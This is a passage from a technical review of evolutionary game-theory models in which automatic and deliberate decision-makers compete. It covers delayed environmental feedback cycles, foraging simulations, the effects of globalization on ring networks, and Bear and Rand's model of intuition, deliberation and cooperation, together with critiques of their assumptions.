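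Planners stop spreading at 97% of the population, when the world has become comfortable enough for automatic agents to earn as much as they do. Automatic agents then spread, because they benefit from the improvements without giving up any payoff to exercise control. By the time the population is evenly split again, *p* is only 0.34 and automatic agents are well ahead, although the same split favoured planners while their share was rising. The improvements decay too slowly to stop the planners' decline at 41%. Their share keeps falling until *p* has climbed back to 0.65, when they make up about one agent in 200.

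The extra cost *w* keeps these swings from dying out. Planners do better than automatic agents whenever *p* is above *c* + *w*(1 − *x*). That threshold is just above 0.5 when almost everyone plans and close to 0.65 when almost nobody does. Planners therefore stay common for longer and, once rare, take longer to recover. If *w* were zero, the threshold would be 0.5 in both cases, and each swing would be smaller than the one before.

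Average fitness, which Rand and colleagues use as a stand-in for population size, moves between about 0.20 and 0.58 during the cycle. It peaks when planners have already fallen to about 15% of the population, because the environment is still fairly comfortable and most agents avoid the fitness penalty of control. It briefly exceeds 0.5, the most a population of planners could reach, and then crashes.

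The cycle doesn't change the average mix. Over a full cycle, *p* returns to its starting value, so its average must equal the average share of automatic agents. The mix also returns to where it started, so the average payoff gap must be zero. These two conditions also define the balance point, so planners still make up 41% of the population on average.

Under the replicator equation, planners can recover from any share above zero, but in a real group of 100 people, half a percent is less than one person, so there would be no planners left. Rand and colleagues acknowledge that a finite population might die out at the bottom of a cycle, unless mutation or migration brought planning back.

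### Variants of the model

Automatic agents may take time to affect planners' costs, so Rand and colleagues gave the extra cost its own lag, τ_w. They found that cycles then require the surroundings to respond substantially more slowly than the extra cost does. In their example, *c* is 0.5, the extra cost can reach 0.3, and the lags are 50 for the surroundings and 10 for the extra cost. With the other values fixed, the stability condition implies that the cycles would persist until τ_w reached about 20.

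In another variant, the extra cost depends on how much automatic agents consume as well as on how many there are, so it becomes *w*(1 − *p*)(1 − *x*). In the harshest world, automatic agents have nothing to consume and impose no cost, so a lone planner's only cost is *c* and planners can always spread from small numbers. Neither type can then exclude the other, and cycles are possible however large *w* is.

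The threshold variant keeps this consumption-based cost but replaces gradual change with a tipping point. Planners need spare time and energy to innovate, so *p* falls only while their combined payoff, *x f*_C, is above a threshold *T*, and rises while it is below. If *T* is greater than 1 − *c*, even a population made up entirely of planners cannot improve the world, so it stays harsh and planners take over. If *T* is lower and *w* is positive, cycles require a long lag, as in the basic model.

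In all these cases automatic agents harm planners, but planners can also profit from them, for instance by selling unhealthy snacks to impulsive buyers. This makes *w* negative. A negative *w* rules out cycles in the basic model because each new planner leaves fewer customers for the others, which stabilizes the mix of the two types.

In the threshold variant, cycles are still possible when *w* is negative, but only if the environment responds quickly. The environment is now what destabilises the population. When it gets harsher, automatic agents have less to spend, so planners earn less from them and innovate less, which makes the environment harsher still. For cycles to occur, this feedback must act faster than the stabilising effect of planners running out of customers. With *c* = 0.2, *w* = −0.2 and *T* = 0.5, the lag must be below 0.125. This value can't be compared with lags in the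 basic model because the time scales are not comparable.

Planners who profit enough from automatic agents can survive even when control has no advantage in decision-making. With *c* = 0.2, *w* = −0.4 and a threshold below 0.5, the population settles at half planners and half automatic agents in a perfectly comfortable environment. Planners lose 0.2 to the cost of control but gain 0.2 from automatic agents, so both types earn 1.

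Rand and colleagues conclude that cycles are a robust feature of this kind of feedback. The variants support this conclusion when automatic agents harm planners and the environment changes slowly. However, the last case shows that whether a long lag causes or prevents cycles depends on which type benefits from the other.

### Feedback in the foraging model

Toupo and colleagues had already found cycles in 2015 by adding feedback to the foraging model. In one version, planners intensify competition because they are better fed, so the population grows denser and speed matters more. The automatic agents' advantage, β, therefore moves towards the share of planners, *x*, following β′ = (*x* − β)/τ.

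When everyone plans, β reaches 1. The constant model's condition for keeping out automatic agents, β < (1 − ρ)/(*a* + ρ), then simplifies to ρ < (1 − *a*)/2. Toupo and colleagues set *a* to 0.8, so control takes over if ρ is below 0.1. (Their preprint gives the bound as (*a* + 1)/2, which must be a misprint, because it would put the limit at 0.9 and contradict their own results.)

Cycles can occur when ρ is between 0.1 and 0.52, but only if the lag exceeds a threshold that depends on ρ. The threshold is lowest, at 104.47, when ρ is about 0.23, and it is about 200 when ρ is 0.4. When ρ is above 0.52, the two types coexist however long the lag is.

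The upper limit corresponds to the general model's requirement that *w* be positive. In both models, cycles occur only if an immediate effect favours planners as they become more common. In the foraging model, this effect exists only while food is scarce. With *a* = 0.8, it disappears when planners' chance of acquiring food, *p*_C, reaches 0.4, which happens at the balance point when ρ is 0.52.

In another version, planners enrich the environment, so ρ drifts towards *x* while β stays fixed. With *a* = 1.5, Toupo and colleagues report cycles for β between 0.249 and 0.4 and lags above 446.3. The preprint labels this range as ρ, but ρ varies in this version and the range belongs to β. Recalculating from their equations gives slightly higher minimums of 0.254 for β and 453 for the lag. If β is above 0.4, planners who are rare in a poor environment lose so much food to fast rivals that their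 numbers cannot recover, and automatic agents take over.

Planners can take over completely in the version where they intensify competition, provided food is scarce enough that rationing outweighs any advantage from speed. They can never do so in the version where they enrich the environment, because they would make food so reliable that rationing gained them nothing.

When planners enrich the environment and *a* is 0.5, some values of β and τ lead to lasting cycles, a stable mix or a takeover by automatic agents, depending on the starting mix of the two types. Toupo and colleagues also let planners affect both ρ and β, and found cycles in simulations with *a* = 1.5 and lags of 1,500 and 1,000.

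They too describe cycles as a robust feature of feedback. This seems fair for the first version but too strong for the second. With *a* = 1.5, cycles in the second version occur only in a band of β about 0.15 wide, and the lag must be more than four times the minimum needed in the first version.

### When feedback leads to cycles in general

Many other systems have the same structure. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) develops a general theory of two strategies that change their environment and respond to it. The basic model of Rand and colleagues is a special case of this theory, and so is competition between legumes and grasses. Legumes use some of their energy to add nitrogen to poor soil, and the enriched soil then favours grasses, which don't use energy this way. Legumes correspond to planners and grasses to automatic agents.

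Tilman and colleagues show that the outcome depends on four incentives and on how fast the environment responds. Two are incentives to lead a change, which means switching strategy first, in each state of the environment. The other two are incentives to follow, which means switching after everyone else has. If leading pays in both directions, cycles occur only if following also pays, the product of the two incentives to follow exceeds the product of the two incentives to lead, and the environment responds slowly enough.

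In the model of Rand and colleagues, the first agent to start planning in a harsh world gains 1 − *c* − *w*, and the last gains 1 − *c*. In a comfortable world, the first agent to stop planning gains *c*, and the last gains *c* + *w*. With *c* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.15, the last agents' gains (the incentives to follow) multiply to 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325, and the first agents' gains (the incentives to lead) multiply to 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. If *w* is zero, the products are equal and the condition for cycles fails. In their supplementary information, Tilman and colleagues derive the same critical lag as Rand and colleagues and confirm that no lag, however long, produces cycles when *w* is zero.

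In these models, overuse of a shared resource is not enough by itself to produce cycles, such as boats overfishing, cutting back when stocks collapse and overfishing again when they recover. In the simplest fishing model, the incentive to lead equals the incentive to follow, and the population settles at a stable mix of heavy and light fishing. Letting the price of fish fall as catches rise doesn't produce cycles either, because it affects all boats in the same way. Cycles can appear if each fishing method becomes more efficient as more people use it, for instance because they learn from one another.

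Whether *w* must be positive for cycles to appear also depends on the kind of lag in the model. In Rand and colleagues' equation, *p* starts to change as soon as the mix of agents does. But some improvements, such as a dam, have no effect until they are finished. If *p* instead equalled the share of automatic agents τ units of time earlier, then with *c* = 0.5 and *w* = 0, cycles would appear once τ exceeded about 6.3.

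In *Cooperator driven oscillation in a time-delayed feedback-evolving game*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2021) found such cycles in a model of people who share a renewable resource. Cooperators put part of their harvest back, while defectors keep everything and risk a fine. The model has no equivalent of *w*. In one example, the population settled at a stable mix when reinvestment took 50 units of time to have an effect, but oscillated permanently when it took 59. When cooperators instead put back a fixed amount, the delay didn't change the outcome, because the state of the resource no longer affected which type did better. In the class of games studied in *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025), a delay can set off cycles only if the delayed effect is stronger than the immediate one.

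Oscillation does not always require a slow environment. Tilman and colleagues discuss an earlier model that can oscillate at any speed of feedback. In that model, the environment keeps improving while the share of cooperators is above a threshold and keeps deteriorating while the share is below it. Ito and Yamamichi (2024), in *A complete classification of evolutionary games with environmental feedback*, reproduced this result and extended the model to more types of game. They found that bistability was widespread, so many populations with feedback would end up in one of two states and stay there.

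The critical lag therefore applies to environments that would eventually settle if the mix of agents stopped changing. Soil fertility and public institutions may behave this way, but a fish stock that collapses below a certain size may not.

### The collapse of past societies

Both groups suggest that these cycles may help explain why some advanced societies collapsed. Toupo and colleagues write that their model "sheds light on historical cycles" in planning and technological innovation. Rand and colleagues are more cautious and call the evidence "at best suggestive". They cite Jared Diamond's book *Collapse* (2005), an article by Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger on cultural innovation and population change, a study by Schwindt and colleagues of the social consequences of climate change in the Mesa Verde region of North America, and a 2012 work by Turner and Sabloff. They offer no data on how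 people in these societies made decisions, but infer from the societies' advanced technology that at least some people used controlled processing.

The researchers also mention two rival explanations for a society's collapse. A drought or another outside shock may have brought it down, or the planners may have overused the technology they invented. The researchers instead propose that planners used the technology wisely, but that it allowed short-sighted people to flourish until the society could no longer sustain itself.

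Another possible explanation is that people who think carefully free-ride. A farmer who calculates that one more goat will profit the household, while everyone shares the damage to the pasture, is using controlled processing. Rand and colleagues accept that control may lead to collapse in such dilemmas. The mathematics cannot separate this explanation from theirs, because the same equations can describe planners, cooperators or legumes. A good fit between the model and a population's rise and fall would be evidence of delayed feedback, but little evidence of how people were thinking.

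The order of events might be more informative. In the example with a lag of 50, planning begins to decline well before average fitness peaks, and the crash comes later still. If a collapse was caused by an outside shock, or by planners overusing their own technology, planning should still be common when conditions get worse. An archaeologist could look for traces of planning, such as food stores large enough for several bad years or regular repairs to canals and terraces, and compare the timing of their decline with changes in population, diet and soil. Finding that the traces became rarer while people were still well fed would favour the model. Even this evidence would be ambiguous, because people also stop repairing canals when a government weakens or a war begins.

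One collapse could not show that a society was in a limit cycle, because a population that starts far from the balance point can overshoot it and fall back before settling, even when the lag is too short for lasting cycles. Researchers would need records of several rises and falls in the same society, or comparable records from many societies, and evidence that habits of planning spread faster than their benefits arrived. This may be plausible for irrigation or forestry, where the benefits can take decades, but nobody has estimated the lag or the two costs for any society.

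### The overuse of antibiotics

Rand and colleagues also apply the model to antibiotics. Careful research produces the drugs, which make infections less dangerous. People then use them thoughtlessly until bacteria become resistant. This example should be easier to study than an ancient society, because doctors record prescriptions and laboratories measure resistance.

The drug resistance example may not fit the model. Rand and colleagues first describe resistance as a harm that lags behind the benefits of a drug, but later say that overuse does harm quickly while new drugs take a long time to develop. The model could accommodate both descriptions, since *p* responds slowly in either direction and the extra cost is immediate, but they don't say which part of the harm corresponds to *p* and which to the extra cost.

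Another problem is that *w* is positive only if careless use hurts careful doctors or patients more than careless ones. Rand and colleagues say it does but cite no evidence. Resistant bacteria infect both groups, and a loss that everyone shares has no effect in the replicator equation. Competition could hurt careful doctors more. If patients leave a doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics, that doctor loses more when many other doctors will prescribe them.

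Free-riding, rather than thoughtlessness, is again a plausible explanation for the overuse of antibiotics. *Steering eco-evolutionary game dynamics with manifold control* lists this overuse with overgrazing, overfishing and vaccine refusal as problems in which individual behaviour and a shared resource affect each other. A patient may correctly reason that a course of antibiotics has a small chance of helping and that almost all the harm from resistance will fall on other people.

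An experiment could help distinguish the two explanations. If needless prescriptions are mostly automatic, asking doctors to stop and justify each one to themselves should reduce them, even if nobody else sees the answer. If doctors are responding to incentives, they should change their behaviour mainly when the incentives change. To test for cycles, researchers would also need prescription records covering several generations of drugs. The model implies that careful prescribing should become rarer after each new drug makes infections less dangerous, and more common again only after resistance has spread.

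## Computer simulations of mixed decision-makers, growing populations and global contact

The equations for foraging and for delayed feedback assume that each agent is either entirely automatic or entirely controlled, and that the population is so large that chance averages out. Real people use both kinds of thinking, and a group may be small enough to lose a habit by chance or to die out. Computer simulations can include these possibilities because they can track each agent separately.

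### Foragers that use both kinds of thinking

Tomlin and colleagues published their foraging simulation in 2015, a month before the foraging equations appeared. Each agent acts automatically by default and uses control instead with probability *C* (unrelated to *c*, the fixed cost of control). An agent with *C* = 0.3 uses control in 30% of time steps, whether or not food or a rival is nearby, so it cannot reserve control for the moments when it would help most.

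Every agent has an energy level, which drops by a fixed amount in each step and rises when the agent eats. A meal gives more energy to a hungry agent than to a well-fed one. An agent acting automatically eats everything it finds and cannot use its stored food. An agent using control considers its energy, its stored food and how often it has been finding food, then eats the amount that is best for its long-run energy and stores the rest.

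When two agents reach the same good, one acting automatically always beats one using control, and two agents acting in the same way have equal chances. Tomlin and colleagues also tried contests that the automatic agent won only some of the time, and the results were similar as long as it won more than half of them.

An agent's fitness is its average energy, which the researchers calculated in advance from 30,000 simulations of 1,000 steps each and looked up during the evolutionary runs. Food arrives at random in these simulations, so planners go through periods of scarcity, which Toupo and colleagues leave out of their fitness formula. But because the evolutionary runs use averages, no single agent can starve through bad luck, and chance affects only which agents reproduce and how their offspring mutate.

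The program simulates selection with the Wright-Fisher process, a standard model in population genetics. The whole population is replaced each generation, and fitter agents are more likely to become parents. A new agent inherits its parent's *C*, but 5% of the time the value moves up or down by 0.02. Every run starts with *C* = 0, so a lineage needs at least 50 upward mutations to become wholly controlled.

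Tomlin and colleagues ran populations of different fixed sizes for 100,000 generations at three levels of richness, which is the chance of finding a good in one step. The levels were 0.005, 0.025 and 0.125, or on average one good every 200, 40 and 8 steps. Larger populations favoured automaticity because agents contested more goods. Richer environments favoured it too, because saving food matters less when the next meal will come soon. Control therefore persisted over a wider range of population sizes when food was scarce. In richer environments, some population sizes produced intermediate values of *C*, with agents using control part of the time.

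This broadly matches the foraging equations, in which control wins in poor worlds with little competition. The simulation did not show the bistability that Toupo and colleagues found in worlds that are both poor and highly competitive, but it could easily miss it. When food is scarce, two agents rarely reach the same good, so a poor world becomes competitive only if the population is very large. And since every population starts automatic, a bistable world would probably look like one in which automaticity always wins.

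### Populations that grow and environments that improve

Tomlin and colleagues then let the population change size. It gained a small, fixed number of agents in each generation when average energy was above a threshold, and lost the same number when it was below. They used the poorest environment for all these runs.

If the threshold is low, a small population first evolves a high level of control because its members rarely compete for food. They become well fed, the population grows, contests become common, and control declines. A population that starts large reaches the same final state without a period of high control. With an intermediate threshold, small and large populations both settle at a moderate level of control.

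If the threshold is high, only careful use of food can sustain the population, so a population of automatic decision-makers shrinks from the start. Small populations die out before control can evolve, but large ones last long enough for control to spread and halt the decline. They then grow again and end up using control almost all the time.

The equations cannot produce this result, because they track only the shares of the two types. It is hard to say how often control would arrive too late in reality, because the line between survival and extinction depends on how many agents the population loses in each generation and how far a mutation can raise *C*, and the researchers chose both values for convenience. They also note that a wholly automatic population could not have grown so large in this environment, so the surviving populations would have had to come from somewhere else.

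In these runs, control rises and falls once, then settles. Repeated cycles appeared when Tomlin and colleagues fixed the population at 10,000 and let richness vary instead. They assumed that innovation takes both planning and spare energy. Richness therefore rises by a fixed amount each generation while average energy times average *C* is above a threshold. It falls by the same amount while the product is below the threshold, but richness never drops below its starting value.

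In environments that start out poorest, even planners have too little energy to improve anything, and in those that start out richest, control never evolves. In between, control spreads and the environment improves until saving food no longer gives much advantage. Automaticity then returns, the environment declines to its starting richness, and control begins to spread again. Raising the threshold from its lowest value left fewer populations able to improve their environment, but made the cycles larger. At the highest threshold, only two populations improved their environment at all.

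This model has no lag τ. Like the tipping-point model that Tilman and colleagues discuss, it may not need a slow environment to produce cycles.

### Automatic rules that evolve

Assuming that automatic agents eat everything they find puts them at an obvious disadvantage, so Tomlin and colleagues tested a more flexible rule. Each agent inherits a target energy level, which mutates from generation to generation, as *C* does. When it acts automatically, the agent eats from both the food it has found and the food it has stored until it reaches the target or runs out. An agent with a low target leaves some food for later, so selection can produce a habit of saving food that involves no planning.

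Control still rose and fell in growing populations, and still cycled when it enriched the environment. Tomlin and colleagues argue that this happens because planners adjust faster than an inherited target can, so the automatic rule is temporarily out of date whenever the environment changes.

This is plausible, but the test does not isolate the speed of adjustment, because controlled agents also use more information. They take the size of their store into account, while automatic agents stop eating at the same energy level whether their store is full or nearly empty. A rule with two inherited targets, one for a full store and one for an empty store, would be just as automatic and might remove much of control's advantage. Tomlin and colleagues add that people can pass on habits by imitation, which is faster than genetic change. If a society's customs about saving changed as quickly as its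 environment, control would be less useful.

In the runs they describe, they kept the other two main assumptions, that control always loses most contests for food and always finds the best plan. The equations of Toupo and colleagues rest on much the same assumptions, and David Rand and Jonathan Cohen worked on both papers. The agreement between the papers is a useful check on the mathematics, but it is not evidence that people who stop to think lose out to people who don't.

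### Chance and population size in the general model

Rand and colleagues turned their general feedback model into a simulation of 100 agents. Agent *i* uses control with probability *x*ᵢ, and its fitness is the average of the two payoffs, weighted by how often it uses each kind of processing:

*f*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ(1 − *c* − *w*(1 − *x*)) + (1 − *x*ᵢ)(1 − *p*).

Here *x* is the average of all the agents' probabilities.

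In each generation, the program picks a learner and a teacher at random. The chance that the learner copies the teacher's probability of using control is 1/(1 + e^(−10*d*)), where *d* is the teacher's fitness minus the learner's. This chance is 50% if their fitness is equal and 73% if the teacher's is higher by 0.1. Occasionally, a mutation instead sets the learner's probability of using control to a random value between 0 and 1.

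With *c* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.15, Rand and colleagues tried lags of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 generations, and a stable mix gave way to oscillations once the lag was long enough. In the equations, the critical lag for these values is about 27.5 units of time. At most one agent in 100 changes in each generation of the simulation, so if every agent were wholly automatic or wholly controlled, one unit of time near the balance point would correspond to about 20 generations. The critical lag would then be about 550 generations, well above the shortest lag tried and below the other two.

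Agents that mix both kinds of processing should need a longer lag than this, because imitation can change a population only if its members differ, and mixed agents tend to differ less than pure types do. If everyone used controlled processing 41% of the time, for example, nobody would have a different strategy to copy.

Chance matters most at the bottom of a cycle, when a group of 100 could easily have no planners left. The simulated group recovers because mutation keeps producing new ones. The simulation therefore shows that cycles can continue in a small group if someone occasionally tries planning again, but not how likely a group is to lose planning for good.

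In another version, Rand and colleagues let the population grow and shrink. The environment can support 30 agents plus the sum of all the agents' probabilities of using control. One agent is born in each generation, and if the population exceeds the limit, agents die at random until it no longer does. If the agents' average probability of using control is *x*, a full population of *N* agents satisfies *N* = 30 + *xN*, so *N* = 30/(1 − *x*). The limit is 60 agents if they use control half the time and 300 if they use it 90% of the time.

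With a lag of 10,000 generations, population size rose and fell with control. Rand and colleagues present this as a direct demonstration of booms and crashes, but the simulation's rules build in most of the result. The rules make the population limit rise with control and keep the population from falling below 30, so no crash can end in extinction. Population size also has no effect on payoffs. In Tomlin and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, growth itself undermines control by making contests more common.

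### Neighbours and the wider world

In all of these models, everyone affects everyone else equally. Mosleh, Kyker and colleagues (2020), in *Globalization and the rise and fall of cognitive control*, asked what happens when some effects reach only an agent's neighbours. They placed 100 agents in a ring, each with one neighbour on either side, and used the same payoffs as Rand and colleagues. Direct contact between agents, which determines the extra cost *w*, could be local or global. So could the environment (a village well is local, the ozone layer global), which determines *p*, and learning, which determines whom an agent can copy.

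The paper uses the opposite sign for *w*. In this report, as before, a positive *w* means that automatic agents harm planners, and a negative *w* means that planners benefit from them.

The paper's supplement explains why the scale of contact matters. When contact is local, an agent's neighbourhood consists of itself and its two neighbours. At most two-thirds of a wholly controlled agent's neighbourhood can therefore be automatic, so at most two-thirds of *w* applies to that agent. When contact is global, almost all of *w* can apply. Global contact therefore hurts control if *w* is positive and helps it if *w* is negative.

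The same reasoning applies to the environment, except that a global environment reduces control whatever the value of *w*. When the environment is local, at most two-thirds of a wholly automatic agent's neighbourhood can be controlled, so its surroundings never become fully comfortable. When the environment is global, the agent benefits from the work of planners everywhere and contributes nothing.

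The table gives the level of control at which neither kind of processing has an advantage, for *c* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.15. The third column uses Mosleh and colleagues' approximate formulas for agents that are wholly automatic or wholly controlled, without the corrections for similarity between neighbours. The last column comes from solving the model's payoffs for a population in which every agent mixes automatic and controlled processing to the same degree. The values in both columns are calculated rather than averaged from the simulation.

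| Contact | Environment | Control with pure types | Control with mixed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Local | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Global | Local | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Local | Global | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Global | Global | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Making the environment global lowers control much more than making contact global does, partly because *w* is small in this example. The simulations ran ten times for each setting, for 80,000 generations each time, and generally agreed with the approximate formulas. Almost every form of globalization substantially reduced control when automatic agents harmed planners, but global contact raised control somewhat when planners profited from automatic agents.

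How far these results apply to globalization depends on how many neighbours count as local. With two neighbours, an agent makes up a third of its own surroundings. With 20, it would make up less than 5%, and local and global effects would be nearly the same unless neighbours tended to think alike. Mosleh and colleagues found similar results in networks where agents had four neighbours on average, and in a ring of 100,000 agents with two neighbours each. But even a village of a few hundred people is closer to the global case than to either of these networks.

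Mosleh and colleagues suggest that policy should encourage contact that benefits planners, for example by helping them market their innovations to people who buy on impulse. This advice depends on an omission in the model, which includes the seller's profit but no harm to the buyer, because automatic agents earn 1 − *p* whatever planners sell them. Yet their own examples of how planners might profit include alcohol, drugs, low-quality news and manipulation. If controlled decision-making became more common in this way, people would not necessarily be better off.

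### Specialists, clusters and synchronized swings

An average of 41% control could mean that everyone uses control 41% of the time, or that 41% of people always use it and the rest never do. These populations look the same in the equations for pure types but different in the simulation. Mosleh and colleagues measured the variance of agents' probabilities of using control, which would be 0 if all agents were the same and 0.25 if half always used control and half never did. With *c* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.15, the variance was at most 0.008 when the environment was local. When the environment was global, the variance was between 0.05 and 0.08 with global contact, and between 0.17 and 0.18 with local contact.

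The researchers found this surprising because local interaction usually preserves differences in models of cooperation. They suggest that agents who share one environment can more easily divide into two types. The payoffs suggest a more direct reason. In a local environment, an agent's own control improves its surroundings, but it benefits from the improvement only when it acts automatically, so it does best by mixing control with automatic action. With local contact, an agent's own control reduces the extra payoff it loses each time it uses control, so it does better to specialize. When both environment and contact are local, the incentive to mix is stronger than the incentive to specialize because *w* is less than 1. When both are global, an agent has almost no effect on its own surroundings, and mixing and specializing do equally well.

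When agents could copy only their neighbours, clusters of similar agents formed around the ring. Mosleh and colleagues measured this clustering as the share of an agent's neighbours who had the same strategy, minus the share of the whole population who did. Clustering was 0 with global learning and 0.65 with local learning in a local environment. With local learning in a global environment, it rose to between 0.70 and 0.74, because a shared environment removes the reward for differing from one's neighbours.

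Clusters also weaken the cycles that a long lag produces. With global learning, the whole population swings between automaticity and control together. With local learning, a successful strategy takes longer to spread, and different parts of the ring swing at different times, so their changes partly cancel out. Swings of the same size therefore require a longer lag, but with a long enough lag the whole ring still alternates between almost entirely automatic and almost entirely controlled.

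Mosleh and colleagues warn that global learning could therefore lead to a worldwide collapse of control, leaving few places from which it could spread again. The synchronized swings make this a reasonable concern, but control cannot disappear for good in the simulation, because the learner adopts a random strategy about once every 100 generations, and half of these strategies use control most of the time. To estimate the risk of permanent loss, researchers would need to make such mutations much rarer and count how often control failed to return under local and global learning.

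## Mathematical models of intuitive and deliberate cooperation

In Tomlin and Mosleh's simulations, agents use control at random, so they cannot save it for decisions that are easy to think through. Adam Bear and David Rand (2016) let agents do this in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, and several later models build on theirs. In these models, which are about helping others rather than finding food, automatic processing is called intuition and controlled processing is called deliberation. Researchers use them to study whether people are helpful by instinct and become selfish when they think, or the other way round.

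### The prisoner's dilemma, played once or repeatedly

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs a player *K* and gives the partner a larger benefit, *B*. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. If the game is one-shot, meaning the players will never meet again, a player earns *K* more by defecting, whatever the partner does. But each player earns *B* − *K* if both cooperate and nothing if both defect.

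Repetition changes the best choice because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. In the repeated game, a cooperator plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. Two such players cooperate throughout. A defector can exploit a tit-for-tat player only once, and in a game that never ends, one round has no effect on the average payoff.

The table gives a player's payoffs for *B* = 4 and *K* = 1, averaged over rounds in the repeated game.

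| Game and choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, cooperate | 3 | −1 |
| One-shot, defect | 4 | 0 |
| Repeated, cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Repeated, defect | 0 | 0 |

These values are the defaults in the 2016 model's program, which Bear posted online as *Code for Bear Rand (2016) PNAS* under the user name adambear91.

### When deliberation is worth its cost

In Bear and Rand's model, each encounter is a repeated game with probability *r* and a one-shot game otherwise. An agent acting on intuition cannot tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both. An agent that deliberates always identifies the game correctly, but deliberating reduces its payoff. The size of the reduction varies because people sometimes have time to think and sometimes do not. It is drawn uniformly from 0 to a maximum, *d*, which is 1 by default.

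A strategy has four parts. Three are the probabilities that the agent cooperates when it acts on intuition, when it deliberates in a one-shot game, and when it deliberates in a repeated game. The fourth is a threshold, *T*, the highest deliberation cost the agent will accept. With *d* = 1, an agent with a threshold of 0.4 deliberates in 40% of its encounters, at an average cost of 0.2 per deliberation.

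An intuitive defector always defects and never deliberates. A dual-process cooperator cooperates by intuition but defects if it deliberates and finds that the game is one-shot. To find its best threshold, consider what deliberation changes. In a repeated game it changes nothing, because the agent would have cooperated anyway. In a one-shot game it leads the agent to defect, which saves *K* whatever the partner does. The agent does not know the game in advance, so the expected saving is the probability of a one-shot game times *K*:

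*T* = (1 − *r*)*K*.

The agent gains on average by deliberating if the cost is below this threshold, and does better to cooperate without thinking if it is above. With *K* = 1, the threshold is 0.4 when 60% of games are repeated and 0.1 when 90% are. It falls because agents who rarely meet strangers gain little by checking whether they are dealing with one.

Dual-process cooperators therefore sometimes help people they will never see again. At the default values, they cooperate in one-shot games with probability *r*, the probability that deliberating costs too much. They would earn more by defecting in those games, but identifying them would cost more than it saved.

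### When intuitive defectors give way

A dual-process cooperator gains over an intuitive defector only by cooperating with its own kind in repeated games. If its kind makes up a share *s* of the population, this gain is *s* *r*(*B* − *K*) per encounter. Its losses do not depend on its partner. It deliberates in a fraction *q* = *T*/*d* of encounters, at an average cost of *T*/2, and when it doesn't deliberate it loses *K* in each one-shot game. The two losses add up to *qT*/2 + (1 − *q*)*T*, so its overall advantage is

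*s* *r*(*B* − *K*) − *T*(1 − *q*/2).

When *s* is close to zero, this is negative for any *r* below 1. A few dual-process cooperators among intuitive defectors always do worse than their neighbours, because hardly anyone returns their cooperation. At the default values with *r* = 0.6, the gain is 1.8*s* and the losses are 0.32, so dual-process cooperators must make up about 18% of the population before they can spread, which makes the system bistable, as in some of the foraging worlds.

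In an infinitely large population, intuitive defectors would therefore never be replaced. Bear and Rand's main calculations use a population of 50, in which 18% is nine agents, and chance can sometimes produce a group of that size. In each step, one agent copies another, and an agent with a payoff 0.1 higher than another's is about 1.8 times as likely to be copied. The program allows 88 strategies. Mutations are very rare in the main calculation, so a new strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears, and the program calculates the share of time the population spends with each strategy.

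In *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (2017), Bear, Kagan and Rand give a simpler test, called risk dominance, which asks which strategy does better when each makes up half the population. If dual-process cooperators win at an even split, they need less than half the population to spread, so chance is more likely to carry a population from defection to cooperation than back. Setting *s* to 1/2 in the formula gives the condition

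*r*(*B* − *K*) > *T*(2 − *q*).

At the default values, *T* and *q* both equal 1 − *r*, so the condition is 3*r* > (1 − *r*)(1 + *r*), or *r*² + 3*r* − 1 > 0. This holds when *r* is above about 0.30. At that point the favoured strategy switches from intuitive defection to dual-process cooperation, and the threshold for deliberating jumps from 0 to 0.70. The threshold then declines as repeated games become more common, so agents deliberate most when repeated games are just common enough to favour cooperation.

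Before that point, dual-process cooperators have a narrow range in which they can remain established in a population but are not favoured to take it over. Once established, they resist every other strategy if *r* is above *K*/*B*, which is 0.25 here. When all partners cooperate in repeated games, cooperating by intuition gains *r*(*B* − *K*) on average and loses (1 − *r*)*K*. The gain exceeds the loss exactly when *r* is above *K*/*B*.

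### The claim that deliberation never increases cooperation

Bear and Rand concluded that "evolution never favors strategies for which deliberation increases cooperation". They were referring to the dual-process defector, which defects by intuition but cooperates if it deliberates and finds that the game is repeated. Someone who needs self-control to overcome selfish impulses would behave this way.

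Such agents fail in the model because deliberating helps them only if their partners have deliberated too. Suppose everyone else is a dual-process defector with threshold *T*. In a repeated game, a partner cooperates with probability *T*/*d*, so an agent gains *r*(*B* − *K*)*T*/*d* on average by deliberating. With *r* = 0.2 and the default values, this gain is 0.6*T*. If others deliberate whenever it costs less than 0.5, the best threshold is 0.3. Once everyone adopts 0.3, the best threshold is 0.18, and it keeps falling toward zero, where everyone is an intuitive defector.

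If *r* is above 1/3, an agent's best threshold is higher than everyone else's, so deliberation increases instead of dying out. But *r* is then also above *K*/*B*, which means repeated games are common enough that agents with cooperative intuitions do better. Dual-process defectors therefore lose whether *r* is above or below 1/3.

A letter by Myrseth and Wollbrant, *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, raises the different objection that altruists die out in the model. A real altruist would cooperate in a one-shot game even after thinking about it, and so would earn less than someone who defects. Myrseth and Wollbrant point to evidence that many people are altruistic, including experiments in which giving to charity activated brain areas associated with reward. They conclude that the model is unsuitable for deciding whether human cooperation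 is intuitive.

This objection limits the model's scope but does not refute it. Bear and Rand show that selection for individual payoff can produce people who help strangers without thinking, but other help for strangers may arise differently. In particular, the model cannot explain why someone who correctly identifies the situation would still choose to help.

### Other distributions of the cost

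The most damaging criticism concerns the assumption that all costs of deliberation up to the maximum are equally likely. Jagau and van Veelen (2017) dropped this assumption in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* and found that dual-process defectors can also evolve under other distributions. According to the announcement of Jagau's 2016 talk on the result, in Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*, hump-shaped distributions such as the normal distribution are enough.

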